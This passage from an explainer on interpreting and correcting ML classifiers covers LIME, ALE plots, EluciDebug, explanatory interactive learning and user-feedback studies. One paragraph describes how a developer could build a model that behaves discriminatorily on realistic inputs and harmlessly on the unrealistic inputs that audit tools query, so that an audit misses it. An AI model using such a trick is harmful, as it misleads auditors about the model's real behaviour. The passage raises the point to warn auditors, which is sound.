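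For other groups, the data lacked information needed to predict the outcome. Patients who had received only two particular drugs for lung disease had identical records but different outcomes, and their admission rate matched that of the whole dataset. No algorithm could separate them using the available features, a problem Meek calls representation error. The team also found many errors among patients who had received a contrast agent before a scan. The order for the agent indicated that a doctor suspected something, but not what the scan revealed.

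The team therefore collected a new dataset of 154,580 patients with their final diagnoses. The table shows the best test AUC for each set of features.

| Data | Best test AUC |
|---|---|
| First dataset, medications | 0.80 |
| Second dataset, medications | 0.68 |
| Second dataset, medications, without patients who had none | 0.80 |
| Second dataset, medications and diagnoses | 0.88 |

The workflow helped explain both the fall and the rise. In the second dataset, 62,776 test patients, about half the total, had no recorded medication. Hospital staff had admitted 11,394 of them, or 18%, close to the 20% rate for all patients. If these patients had needed no medication, one would expect a much lower admission rate, so the team suspected a recording error. The first dataset had contained no such patients.

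Once the model had the diagnoses, almost every explanation consisted of diagnoses instead of medications. But doctors decide on admission at about the time they make the final diagnosis, so the model was using information that would arrive too late to shorten any waits, a problem known as label leakage. The largest group had the diagnosis "Unspecified", and 2,105 of its 2,619 patients had been admitted, an odds ratio of about 18. An earlier hospital policy had allowed doctors to omit the diagnosis if they admitted the patient, so in many of these cases the decision to admit may have led to the "Unspecified" diagnosis that the model used to predict it.

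Krause and colleagues concluded that the model that used only medications was more useful in practice, despite its lower AUC. They already knew that adding diagnoses would delay the prediction. From the explanations, they learned that the model with both relied on diagnoses almost entirely in place of medications, although they had hoped diagnoses would settle only the ambiguous cases. This is good evidence that inspection can overturn a ranking based on AUC alone. However, the doctor and the machine learning expert who used the tool also co-wrote the paper, and the team did not measure whether the chosen model shortened anyone's wait.

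### How LIME explains one prediction

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in 2016, also starts from a single prediction. It builds a simple model that imitates the classifier for inputs close to the original, whereas the 2017 workflow looks for features whose removal changes the label. The *Proceedings of the ACM SIGKDD Workshop on Interactive Data Exploration and Analytics*, edited by Chau, Vreeken and colleagues (2016), include both LIME and Prospector.

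Take the bank's genuine email with a junk score of 0.80, and consider only the words "account" and "password". LIME creates altered versions of the message by deleting words, queries the classifier for each version, and gives more weight to versions that are closer to the original. It then fits a simple model *g*, usually a weighted sum of the features, by minimising

Σ over versions *w*(*z*) · (pred(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

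where *w*(*z*) is the weight of version *z*. The last column of the table shows the scores that the simple model gives.

| Version of the message | Junk score | Weight | Simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Without "account" | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| Without "password" | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Without either | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The simple model adds 0.43 to the score if "account" is present and 0.33 if "password" is present, and LIME reports these two numbers as its explanation. Each number is a compromise, because each word's effect depends on whether the other is present. Deleting "account" lowers the score by 0.50 if "password" is present but by only 0.30 if it is absent.

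The explanation depends on how quickly the weights fall with distance. If all four versions had the same weight, "account" would contribute 0.40. If the version without either word had almost no weight, "account" would contribute close to 0.50. Readers of a LIME explanation should therefore check how well the simple model matches the classifier near the original input, and whether a different weighting changes the conclusion.

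A message with 30 different words has more than a billion possible versions, so LIME uses a random sample instead of trying them all. A second run with a different sample may give somewhat different contributions, especially if the sample is small. LIME also usually limits the explanation to a few features to keep it readable, which can leave out many small effects that add up.

### When the altered case could not exist

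All these methods query the model about cases that nobody has observed, and some of those cases could not exist. If a program sets every patient's weight to 90 kg, the data will include 90 kg toddlers. The model extrapolates far from its training data to make a prediction for such a toddler, but when the predictions are averaged, this one counts as much as the prediction for a real patient.

This can happen even when features are not perfectly correlated. Large observational datasets almost always contain correlated features, according to a slide presentation published by IISE, a professional body for industrial engineers. Krause and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that Prospector assumes independent features. The search in IBM's patent uses only values seen in the database, so each value is realistic by itself but may not be realistic in combination with the patient's other features.

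Removing features can cause the same problem. In the first hospital dataset, every patient had received some medication. If a patient had received only sodium chloride, removing it would create a patient with no medication, and the training data contained no such patients. LIME deletes words at random, which produces messages that nobody would write.

Suppose height and weight rise together so closely in a dataset that either can be calculated from the other. One model uses only height, another uses only weight, and they give the same prediction for every real patient. The partial dependence curve for weight will be flat for the first model and steep for the second. Both curves are correct, since the models compute different things. But their predictions differ only for combinations of height and weight that do not occur, so the difference may not matter to someone who wants to know what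 the models will predict for real patients.

A developer could also exploit this to deceive an auditor by building a model that applies a discriminatory rule to realistic inputs and a harmless one to unrealistic inputs. If the auditor's tool mostly queries unrealistic inputs, its explanation may describe only the harmless rule.

### Staying close to the data

One remedy is a marginal plot, which averages the predictions for only those real patients who have the value in question. This avoids impossible cases but mixes up the effects of correlated features, as noted in the IISE presentation. If a model uses only height, a marginal plot for weight will still slope, because heavier patients tend to be taller.

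The presentation proposes accumulated local effects (ALE) plots instead. The program divides a feature's range into short intervals. For each patient in an interval, it sets the feature to the interval's upper end and then its lower end, and subtracts the second prediction from the first. It averages these differences within each interval and keeps a running total of the averages from left to right.

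For example, suppose two patients have glucose levels between 100 and 120, and their predicted risks rise by 0.05 and 0.07 across that interval, an average of 0.06. Two other patients lie between 120 and 140, and their risks rise by 0.10 and 0.20, an average of 0.15. The ALE curve starts at zero at 100 and reaches 0.06 at 120 and 0.21 at 140. The method moves each patient's glucose by no more than the width of one interval, so the altered patients remain fairly realistic. For the model that uses only height, the ALE curve for weight would correctly be flat.

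ALE plots still average over patients, so if patients A to D were all in the same interval, their changes of +0.2 and −0.2 would cancel as they do in a partial dependence plot. Wide intervals also allow unrealistic changes, while narrow ones may contain too few patients for a reliable average.

ICE plots can address both cancellation and unrealistic values if they mark each patient's actual value with a dot, as Goldstein and colleagues do. Readers can then put less trust in the parts of a curve far from its dot. Yelp's *Now You See Me* (2020) introduces a related display, the Nearby Individual Conditional Expectation plot, which focuses on each case's neighbourhood. Yelp developed it partly because averages are unreliable where data are sparse. For example, a waiting-time model would have little basis for predictions at 0°F if few restaurants were open in such cold. Histograms like those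 in Prospector and *PDPilot* can show users which values of a single feature are rare, but not which combinations of common values are rare.

### A change in the prediction is not a change in the world

Even a realistic change to an input shows only what the model would predict. The hospital model associated vancomycin with admission because doctors give it to patients with serious infections. Removing vancomycin from a patient's record might change the predicted label to "sent home". But withholding the drug from the patient would not cure the infection, and could make a hospital stay more likely.

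When a tool suggests changes to a patient's data, it is easy to confuse predicted risk with real risk. Prospector calculates only changes in predicted risk, although Krause and colleagues describe one of its displays as identifying changes "that reduce the risk of a high risk patient". In Perer's example, lowering the values for BMI and glucose cut the patient's predicted risk by more than half. The patient's real risk would depend on what lowered them. Exercise, medication and an undiagnosed illness could all lower a patient's BMI, with very different consequences for health. A change in BMI might also affect glucose and other features that the tool holds constant.

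A data scientist can use the tool's suggestions to form hypotheses about what would help a patient. Testing those hypotheses requires an experiment, such as a randomised trial, or observational data combined with defensible assumptions about what causes what. More queries to the model cannot replace that evidence, because each query returns only another prediction.

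## Can a person correct a classifier's reasons as well as its answers?

The team at the New York hospital discovered that their most accurate model relied on the wrong information, and they could choose a different one. Someone with a faulty mail filter rarely has that option. A simpler fix would be to specify that "account" is not a sign of junk, if the filter can use that feedback.

### What people want to tell a classifier

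*Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2007) reports a paper mock-up study with 13 students who had no background in computer science. The study used 122 printed emails from the mailbox of an employee of the energy company Enron, which two learning algorithms had sorted into four folders. Each printout explained the choice of folder by showing the rule that applied, a list of keywords or a similar message from the training data.

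Nine of the 13 participants ranked rules as the easiest explanations to understand. When the explanation consisted of similar messages, only four could predict where a new email would go. Keyword explanations worked fairly well, although the words that counted against the chosen folder confused people.

Participants' 500 or so remarks, which included praise and expressions of confusion, contained 331 suggestions.

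| Suggestion | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add or remove a feature | 53% | Use "changes" and "policy" as signs of company news |
| Adjust a feature's importance | 12% | Rank "payroll" above "year" |
| Extract features differently | 10% | Recognise web addresses |
| Combine features | 5% | Treat a first and last name as one unit |
| Use relationships | 4% | File a reply with the message it answers |
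| Other | 16% | Remove the rule that sends leftover messages to one folder |

The algorithms of the time could use only part of this advice. Stumpf and colleagues estimated that 27% of the suggestions would be fairly easy to incorporate, because they concerned features, weights or combinations and required only knowledge of English. Another 24% concerned the same things but required common sense, such as knowing that "qualifications" is a likely word in a job application. The rest needed further research. For example, a program that takes only the text of one email as input cannot use the advice that a message is company news because the chairman sent it. Language models now supply much of the missing knowledge, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current systems could use.

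Participants also made mistakes. They disagreed with the algorithms on 28% of the messages. Judged by the mailbox owner's filing, they were right on 22% of the messages and wrong on 6%, so roughly one in five of their corrections would have introduced an error.

*Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) describes a working email program that let users ask any of nine questions, such as why a message would go to a particular folder, and then edit the answer to change the program's predictions. Earlier experiments had suggested that such edits could improve accuracy, although some users had made the predictions worse.

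### EluciDebug's principles

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) set out rules for this kind of exchange and built a program, EluciDebug, to follow them. Its explanations were meant to be sound, meaning that everything in them is true of the model, and complete, meaning that they leave out nothing the model uses. Explaining a neural network as if it were a decision tree is unsound, because the network works differently. Listing only the ten most important of a model's 10,000 features is incomplete. LIME's explanation of the bank's email is neither fully sound nor complete, because its weights are compromises and it usually covers only a few words.

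A sound and complete explanation of a complicated model could overwhelm the user. EluciDebug avoids this by using a simple model, naive Bayes, and starting with only 10 words. These have the highest information gain, meaning their presence or absence most reduces uncertainty about the class. In the researchers' tests, increasing the number from 10 to 50 did not improve F1.

The other principles concern corrections. Users should be able to correct the explanation itself, so they don't have to translate what they learned into another form of feedback. They should be able to undo any change. The program should always act on their feedback and show even small effects, because people stop giving feedback that seems to make no difference.

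EluciDebug looks like an email program with a folder for each topic. For a selected message, it shows the model's confidence, the sizes of the folders and the words that influenced the prediction. Another panel shows each word the model uses, with one bar per topic. Users can add or remove words and drag the bars up or down. After each change, arrows show whether the model's confidence in each message rose or fell, and a grey background marks messages that have switched topics.

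### What dragging a bar changes

Naive Bayes gives each class a score by multiplying the class's share of the training messages by the probability of each word in the message, once for every time the word occurs. It estimates the probability of word *n* in a class as

Pr(*n*) = (*p*ₙ + *F*ₙ) / (Σ*p* + Σ*F*)

where *F*ₙ is the number of times the word occurs in the training messages of that class, and the sums cover all the words the model uses. The smoothing term *p*ₙ is usually 1 for every word. Without it, a single word that had never appeared in the class would reduce the whole product to zero.

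Smoothing adds a few imaginary occurrences of each word to the class. When the user drags a word's bar up, EluciDebug adds more occurrences of that word. Suppose the model uses ten words, which occur 40 times in total in the hockey messages, and "period" is the word three of those times. The first two rows of the table show the effect of raising the smoothing term for "period" from 1 to 7.

| Situation | *F*ₙ | Σ*F* | *p*ₙ | Σ*p* | Probability |
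|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 3 | 40 | 1 | 10 | 4/50 = 0.08 |
| After the change | 3 | 40 | 7 | 16 | 10/56 = 0.18 |
| Ten times the data, same smoothing | 30 | 400 | 7 | 16 | 37/416 = 0.09 |
| Ten times the data, rescaled smoothing | 30 | 400 | 70 | 160 | 100/560 = 0.18 |

If "period" has a probability of 0.04 in baseball messages, one occurrence now multiplies the odds that a message is about hockey by about 4.5, instead of doubling them. The change also makes every other word slightly less probable in the hockey class, because the probabilities must add up to one. For example, another word that occurred three times drops from 0.08 to 0.07.

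A fixed smoothing term would not be enough, as the third row shows. When the user labels more messages, the real counts grow and outweigh the imaginary ones, so the correction gradually disappears. EluciDebug therefore increases the smoothing in proportion to the counts, as in the last row, and the word keeps the importance the user gave it.

### The EluciDebug experiment

Kulesza and colleagues tested the program with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. Forty used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages. Both groups had 30 minutes to improve a classifier that separated messages about hockey from messages about baseball. The classifier started with five labelled messages on each topic, and another 1,185 were available to label.

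| Average | EluciDebug | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Score for understanding, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| F1 with small sets of words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |

With EluciDebug, people also added about 35 words, removed eight and adjusted the importance of words 18 times. Each action raised F1 by 0.0034 on average, about twice as much as in the other group. But each action took longer. EluciDebug users made about 108 in half an hour, while the other group labelled 182 messages.

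The results reversed when the classifier could use every word. During the session, the labels-only classifier used just ten automatically chosen words, so it missed much of the information in its 182 labelled messages. Afterwards, Kulesza and colleagues built new classifiers from all the words in each person's labelled messages, ignoring the word corrections. The last row of the table therefore compares training on 47 labels with training on 182, and training on 182 gave better results.

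With all the words available, a classifier trained only on the EluciDebug group's labels scored 0.87, slightly higher than the 0.85 achieved with both labels and word corrections on the smaller word sets. This suggests that the word corrections helped partly by making up for the ten-word limit, which the researchers had set to keep the display readable. The study did not test word corrections in a classifier that had both plenty of labels and all the words. Its results support word corrections mainly when there are few messages to label, such as when someone creates a folder for a new project.

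The understanding score measured participants' mental models of how the classifier worked. They had to predict where it would put 12 short messages and explain why. EluciDebug users scored 52% higher, mostly because they recognised influential words that had no obvious connection to the topic. However, the test gave only EluciDebug users a list of important words like the one in the program, so the list may explain part of the difference. Few people in either group understood that folder size mattered, even though EluciDebug displayed it. Across both groups, people who understood the classifier better tended to build better ones, but the correlation was weak (0.28).

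### Deleting misleading words

Naive Bayes has an adjustable number for each word, but many classifiers do not. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, includes an experiment in which people corrected a support vector machine by deleting words from its training data. The classifier sorted posts from online discussion groups into atheism and Christianity. It was 94.0% accurate on held-out posts but only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the same subjects, because it relied on clues such as authors' names and message headers. A version that the researchers had cleaned by hand was 69.0% accurate on the web pages but only 88.6% accurate on the posts, so a developer who looked only at held-out posts would have chosen the model that did worse on the web pages.

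The researchers showed online crowd workers ten posts at a time, with the ten words LIME rated most important in each. The workers, who knew nothing about the web pages or machine learning, marked the words that should not count. The researchers then retrained the classifier without those words, separately for each worker. Ten workers took part in the first round, and each resulting classifier went to five new workers in each later round, so the third round produced 250 classifiers.

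The classifiers became more accurate on the web pages, and each took under 11 minutes of human work in total. Results were better when the program selected posts that together covered many important words than when it selected posts at random. When it selected posts for word coverage, workers removed an average of 200 words, and at least half of the workers agreed on 174 of them.

### Penalising a neural network's reasons

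An author's name is irrelevant in every post, so a person can simply delete it. But the same pixel may show background in one photograph and an animal in the next. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, therefore let people mark irrelevant features separately for each example. They then trained a neural network to minimise

−Σₙ Σₖ *y*ₙₖ ln *ŷ*ₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (*A*ₙⱼ · ∂/∂*x*ₙⱼ Σₖ ln *ŷ*ₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

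The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where *ŷ*ₙₖ is the probability that the network gives class *k* for example *n*, and *y*ₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The second term penalises wrong reasons. *A*ₙⱼ is 1 if a person has marked feature *j* of example *n* as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and the derivative measures how much the network's output changes when that feature changes slightly. The last term discourages large weights θ, and the λs set the balance between the terms.

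In a simple two-class model where a marked feature has weight *w* and one class has probability *p*, the derivative is *w*(1 − 2*p*). If *w* is 3 and *p* is 0.9, the penalty is (3 × −0.8)² = 5.76 before multiplying by λ₁. If the model can reach the same probability with a weight of 1 by relying more on other features, the penalty falls to 0.64.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square revealed the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network was 99.6% accurate on the training images and 55% on the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as for digits without squares.

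In that experiment the researchers marked every training image, which would be expensive to do by hand. In a simpler test, about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the data, were enough to make a network switch from one rule to another. Fifty were enough when every training batch included some of them.

Choosing λ₁ is also difficult. Developers usually choose such settings by checking accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same misleading squares, this check favours networks that use the squares. Ross and colleagues suggest increasing λ₁ until the penalties for wrong answers and wrong reasons are about equal.

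When nobody has marked any features, they propose training a series of networks, each penalized for relying on the features that mattered most to the earlier ones. An expert can choose the network with the most sensible reasons. On the images with grey squares, the second network already reached normal accuracy, though later ones sometimes went back to using the squares.

### Turning a correction into new examples

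The penalty requires a differentiable model. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) presented CAIPI, which works with any classifier. CAIPI selects an unlabelled example by active learning, predicts its class and uses LIME to explain the prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the correct label. If the prediction is right but the explanation includes something irrelevant, the person marks that part. CAIPI then adds the example to the training data and retrains the model.

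When a person marks part of an example as irrelevant, CAIPI creates counterexamples, which are copies of the example with the same label but a different value for that part. For an image with a misleading square, it might add three copies with squares of random shades. Because the label stays the same while the shade varies, the shade becomes less useful for predicting the label.

Teso and Kersting tested this on pictures of clothing with misleading squares. Test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one counterexample per training image, and 85% with three or five. The penalty of Ross and colleagues also gave 85%. These results show what perfect feedback could achieve, because a program simulated the user and corrected tens of thousands of training images without error, which no person would do.

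The model must also be able to express the rule the person has in mind. In another test, counterexamples had little effect on a support vector machine that spread its weight over many features, but worked much better on one that favoured a few.

Teso and Kersting also asked 17 students to watch a simulated program learn a simple rule. Without explanations, 35% believed it had learned the right rule. That share rose to 65% when the explanations came to match the rule and fell to 12% when they did not, although the predictions were the same each time. The explanations affected the students' trust, but the students made no corrections, so the study cannot show whether people would give useful ones.

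### A network that looked at the gel

Researchers call this combination of explanations and corrections explanatory interactive learning, and still use it. For example, *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) applies it to bias in programs that classify people's gender from images. An earlier study shows how it can work with a real expert and a fault nobody had planted.

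In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues trained a network to recognise sugar beet leaves infected with a fungus. They placed small discs of leaf on a nutrient gel and photographed them with a hyperspectral camera, which records many more wavelengths than an ordinary one. The network was 99% accurate, which seemed too good for such a difficult task. When the researchers checked which parts of the images it used, they found it identified infected leaves from the gel, which reflected light differently around infected discs.

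A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, so the researchers marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant in every image. They then retrained the network with a version of Ross and colleagues' penalty. This version applied to the network's last image-processing layer, which represents larger visual patterns, instead of to individual pixels.

The misleading gel appeared in every image, so the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test images with average values. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on healthy leaves and the accuracy on infected leaves.

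| Background of the test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Average of the areas outside the leaf | 81% | 87% |
| Average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

With two classes, a balanced accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. The corrected network clearly relied more on the leaf, but tests on images with artificial backgrounds do not measure how it would perform in a field.

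The correction failed with ordinary colour photographs. Accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and the network kept using the background whatever settings the researchers tried. The corrected hyperspectral network had mainly used wavelengths that a colour photograph does not record. Having an expert tell a network what to ignore doesn't help much if the data contain little else it can use.

Schramowski and colleagues point out that the method assumes the explanations describe the network accurately and the expert's feedback is right. They add that even scientists do not always know the correct reasons for a prediction.

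### Switching off what a network has learned

Correcting examples one at a time can miss a fault that affects the whole model. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) lets people judge the features that a neural network has learned. The paper's text classifiers each had 30 features, and each feature responded to certain short phrases. A person views these phrases as a word cloud, with larger type for stronger responses, and says which class they suggest. If the answer doesn't match the way the network uses the feature, FIND switches the feature off.

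The last layer of the network calculates the class probabilities as softmax((*W* ⊙ *Q*)*f* + *b*), where *f* lists the values of the 30 features, *W* contains their weights for each class, and *b* contains a constant for each class. *Q* starts as a table of ones with the same shape as *W*, and ⊙ multiplies each weight by the matching entry in *Q*. Setting a feature's column in *Q* to zero removes its influence on every class. FIND then retrains the last layer so that the remaining features can compensate.

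Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues asked ten crowd workers about each feature and followed the majority. In one experiment, they used the same discussion groups and web pages about religion as the LIME study. Based on the workers' answers, they switched off about 14 of the 30 features, many of which had responded to the names of people who posted often. F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on the discussion posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages.

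In another experiment, the classifier labeled people as surgeons or nurses from short biographies, and it often misclassified female surgeons and male nurses. Switching off about 11 features reduced a measure of the gender gap in false positives from 0.250 to 0.163, and the equivalent measure for false negatives from 0.338 to 0.149. But the same procedure increased gender bias in a classifier of abusive comments.

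A single feature can mix good evidence with bad, which makes it hard to correct. Most workers kept a feature that responded to "she supervises nursing students" because the phrase gives a real clue to the person's occupation, even though it also gives a clue to gender. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also acknowledge that it would take a lot of work to check all 768 features in the final layer of BERT, a language model from 2018.

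Correcting the reasons of the religion and leaf disease classifiers lowered their accuracy on data that resembled their training data. This is expected, because the corrected classifiers no longer use a shortcut that still works on those data. A developer who tests a correction only on such data may therefore reject a model that would do better elsewhere.

### Better explanations without better behaviour

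A network can also learn to produce better explanations without changing much else. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this with pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds. They added a coloured square, a typical background or a tint over the whole image as a misleading clue to the class. They trained two common image classifiers, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, with several forms of correction, then tested them on images where the clue was random.

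One group of methods penalised or adjusted the explanations, much as Ross and colleagues had done. These methods increased the share of the explanation that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on extra copies of the images with everything except the clothing masked worked better, with average gains of up to 4.8 points. Masking helped most with squares and strong background clues, and less with the tint, which also covered the clothing.

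A derivative describes only how the output responds to a very small change in the input. A network's output can therefore stay the same when the shade of a square changes slightly, yet change a lot when the square disappears. Consistent with this, penalising derivatives improved derivative-based explanations more than explanations that, like LIME's, remove or alter parts of the image. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) makes the related criticism that explanations are fragile and so give training an unreliable signal.

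These gains are much smaller than the recovery from 55% to about 96% that Ross and colleagues reported. The two studies used different networks, images and versions of the penalty, so it is hard to tell which difference matters most. Still, the newer results are a good reason to test a corrected model by removing or changing the misleading clue, not just to check that its explanations look right.

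The quality of human feedback may be less of a problem, at least for simple visual tasks. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) ran two studies in which a total of 713 people saw blurred photographs with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. Their corrections were generally good, and it made little difference whether most of the classifier's mistakes came early or late. But the classifier was fictitious, so the corrections did not change any model. Finding a face also requires no expertise, unlike deciding which parts of a leaf show disease.

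There is less evidence about language models. Dembinsky and colleagues tested only image classifiers, but they expect similar problems with language models, which can give a persuasive written reason that is not what caused the answer. *Promptimizer* let people explain a language model's mistakes, but the filters these people made were no more accurate than those an automatic method built from their labels.

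## When does human feedback make a classifier worse?

Feedback sometimes lowers a classifier's accuracy. When the classifiers could use every word, EluciDebug's users ended up with worse classifiers than people who only labelled messages. In ManiMatrix, a click that corrects one case can cause another to be misclassified. Some feedback does harm because it is mistaken, but even a correct label can do harm if the classifier has seen very few examples.

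### Too few examples to be stable

In 2008, Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues asked students to correct a program that sorted emails into five folders (*Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces*). The program showed the ten words that best explained its choice of folder, and the students could add words, remove them or raise their weights. The program started with 50 filed messages, and the students had 40 minutes to work through 50 more.

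In preliminary work, the researchers had turned such corrections into fixed constraints on naive Bayes, which lowered accuracy or barely changed it. The new program gave feedback more influence. It scored each folder for every unfiled message by adding up the weights of the user's chosen words for that folder. If "court" had a weight of 2.0 for the bankruptcy folder and "meeting" had 0.5 for company news, a message with both words scored 2.0 and 0.5, a gap of 1.5. The program then filed the ten messages with the widest gaps and trained naive Bayes on them as if their folders were correct. One badly chosen word could therefore add ten wrong labels to a training set that started with 50.

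The researchers compared the result with a classifier that learned from the mailbox owners' real folders and no keywords. Keyword feedback improved accuracy for 60% of participants (18 of the 30 whose data remained), but the changes ranged from a 46% loss to a 54% gain. The classifier with keyword feedback also beat one trained on the participants' own folder choices in 60% of cases, with a similar range. If keywords were as likely to hurt as to help, 18 or more of 30 people would improve about 18% of the time. The study is therefore better evidence that keyword feedback has large effects than that it usually helps.

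To find out what caused the swings, the researchers gave one participant's classifier correctly labelled messages one at a time. Its accuracy fluctuated wildly until it had received about 70. After 50 messages, it recognised many of the messages that belonged in the "Systems" folder, but after the 51st it recognised almost none. The researchers saw the same behaviour in every participant's classifier. The first 50 messages arrived sorted by folder, which explains some of the early jumps, but the drop after the 51st shows that one correct example can greatly shift the boundaries between classes.

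The program highlighted every message whose predicted folder had changed. Twelve participants complained about what the researchers called a "wall of red", in which one small edit moved most of the inbox. Sixteen complained that the program learned too little from them. An undo button helped with the first problem. Participants used it for only 1.3% of their keyword changes, but they were more likely to use it when a change had moved many messages to the wrong folders. Stumpf and colleagues concluded that learning algorithms need to incorporate this kind of feedback more gradually.

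### Fixing the case in view

A person who corrects a classifier usually looks at one example or feature at a time, but the correction affects many others. For example, someone might remove the word "account" from an email filter's features so that it stops flagging a legitimate message from a bank. That word may also have helped the filter catch dozens of fraudulent messages that aren't on the screen.

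Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, tested whether such local decisions improve the model overall. They asked 25 people with machine learning training or experience to improve a classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and used about 6,460 words and short phrases. Each participant saw 56 of the most informative words in turn, with ten examples of each word in use and the classifier's F1 score with and without it. If the participant judged a word irrelevant, the program removed it and retrained the model.

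Participants removed 28 words on average. On 2,500 test reviews, F1 fell from 0.774 to 0.763, a change small enough to be due to chance. Some participants improved their classifiers and others made them worse, and the researchers could not find what distinguished the two groups. Even for the classifiers that ended up better, F1 rose and fell along the way.

Participants relied mainly on their own sense of a word. In a statistical model of their decisions, the word's emotional strength counted about three times as much as the displayed change in F1. A larger group of 100 crowd workers, who saw invented scores, decided in much the same way. Relying on intuition harms the classifier when people remove a useful feature because it looks wrong. Qu, Arguello and Wang describe product reviews in which the word "problems" predicts a positive opinion, perhaps because satisfied customers write that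 they had no problems.

Wu and colleagues then simulated users in 97,200 runs, varying the data, the algorithm and the way of choosing words. One kind of simulated user took the most badly misclassified text and changed its features until the classifier got it right. The researchers expected this to do the most harm, but it did no worse than the other strategies, none of which improved the classifiers overall. The simulation checked each set of changes against other examples before keeping it, and such a check may make repairing a single case less harmful.

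The researchers suggest that tools should show users how the whole model behaves before asking them for changes, and should treat a user's choice as uncertain evidence that later feedback can outweigh. They also recommend broader kinds of feedback. For example, a developer could help a classifier recognise texts about wildcats by adding a measure of similarity in meaning that covers "tiger" and "leopard" together, instead of judging each species' name separately.

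People do not always notice that their feedback has made a classifier worse, even when they see its effects immediately. *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues, 2007) tested a program that recommends news by comparing each article with a profile of up to 100 weighted words from articles the user has read. Users could add or remove words, and the recommendations changed at once. An earlier study by Waern had found that editing improved poor profiles but harmed good ones. People in that study had to wait to see the effects of their edits, so Ahn and colleagues expected that an instant response would help users learn from their mistakes.

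Ten students collected articles for reports on two topics, school security and food contamination. Each student used the editable version for one topic and an ordinary version for the other. With the editable version, 75% of the articles they selected were relevant, compared with 87% with the ordinary one, and they covered fewer of the main events. The table shows the share of the program's top 20 recommendations that were relevant for each of the five students who could edit their profile for school security.

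| Words added | Words removed | Relevant recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0 | 0 | 94% |
| 2 | 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 4 | 84% |
| 1 | 15 | 30% |

The pattern was much weaker for food contamination. It does not prove that editing caused the poor recommendations, because people with poor recommendations have more reason to edit. The comparison between the two versions is better evidence of harm, though it covers only ten people. *NewsMe*, by Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky, studied another news program with editable profiles and likewise advised caution.

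Ahn and colleagues suspect that the students could not tell good recommendations from bad ones, since they rated the editable version at least as highly. They also suggest that students may have removed some words to push down stories they already knew, which the program kept recommending. Removing "spinach" would hide a familiar report about contaminated spinach, but it would also hide new reports about the same outbreak. A student who wanted new information could use the profile only to indicate which words were interesting.

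### Counting the same evidence twice

Many of these tools show people what the model has learned and then ask for their feedback. If what people see influences them, their answers partly repeat the training data. A program that treats those answers as new information counts the same evidence twice, so the model relies more on any accidental patterns in the data.

*User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to subtract the repeated part. Its program predicts the star ratings of kitchen products from the words in reviews. The program predicts a number, so it isn't a classifier, but the problem is the same. It estimates the probability that each word is relevant to the rating and shows the estimate on a slider, which the person can move.

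The correction assumes that people combine the estimate with their own knowledge according to Bayes' theorem. In terms of odds, which are the probability divided by one minus the probability, the theorem gives

odds of the person's answer = odds of the program's estimate × strength of the person's own evidence

The program has both odds, so it can divide one by the other to recover the strength of the person's evidence. A strength of 1 means the person added no evidence. The table shows this calculation for three words, treating the study's average answers as one person's. The last column shows the result if the program instead treated the answer as independent evidence and multiplied the two odds.

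| Word | Program's estimate | Person's answer | Strength of own evidence | Result of double counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| best | 0.89 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 0.99 |
| steel | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| recommend | 0.16 | 0.74 | 14.9 | 0.35 |

For "best", the person almost agreed with the program, but counting the program's estimate twice would turn 0.89 into near certainty. For "recommend", the person strongly disagreed. Their answer of 0.74 already takes the program's low estimate into account, so counting that estimate again would lower the result to 0.35. With the correction, the result for each word, taken alone, is the person's answer.

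The test had 48 participants, all students or researchers, and the analysis covers the answers of 45. Participants judged 70 words for a model trained on only 500 reviews. For 22 participants, the sliders started at the program's estimates, and for the other 23 they started at zero. The table gives the mean squared error on 4,649 other reviews, where lower is better.

| Starting position of the sliders | No feedback | Feedback as given | Feedback after correction |
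|---|---|---|---|
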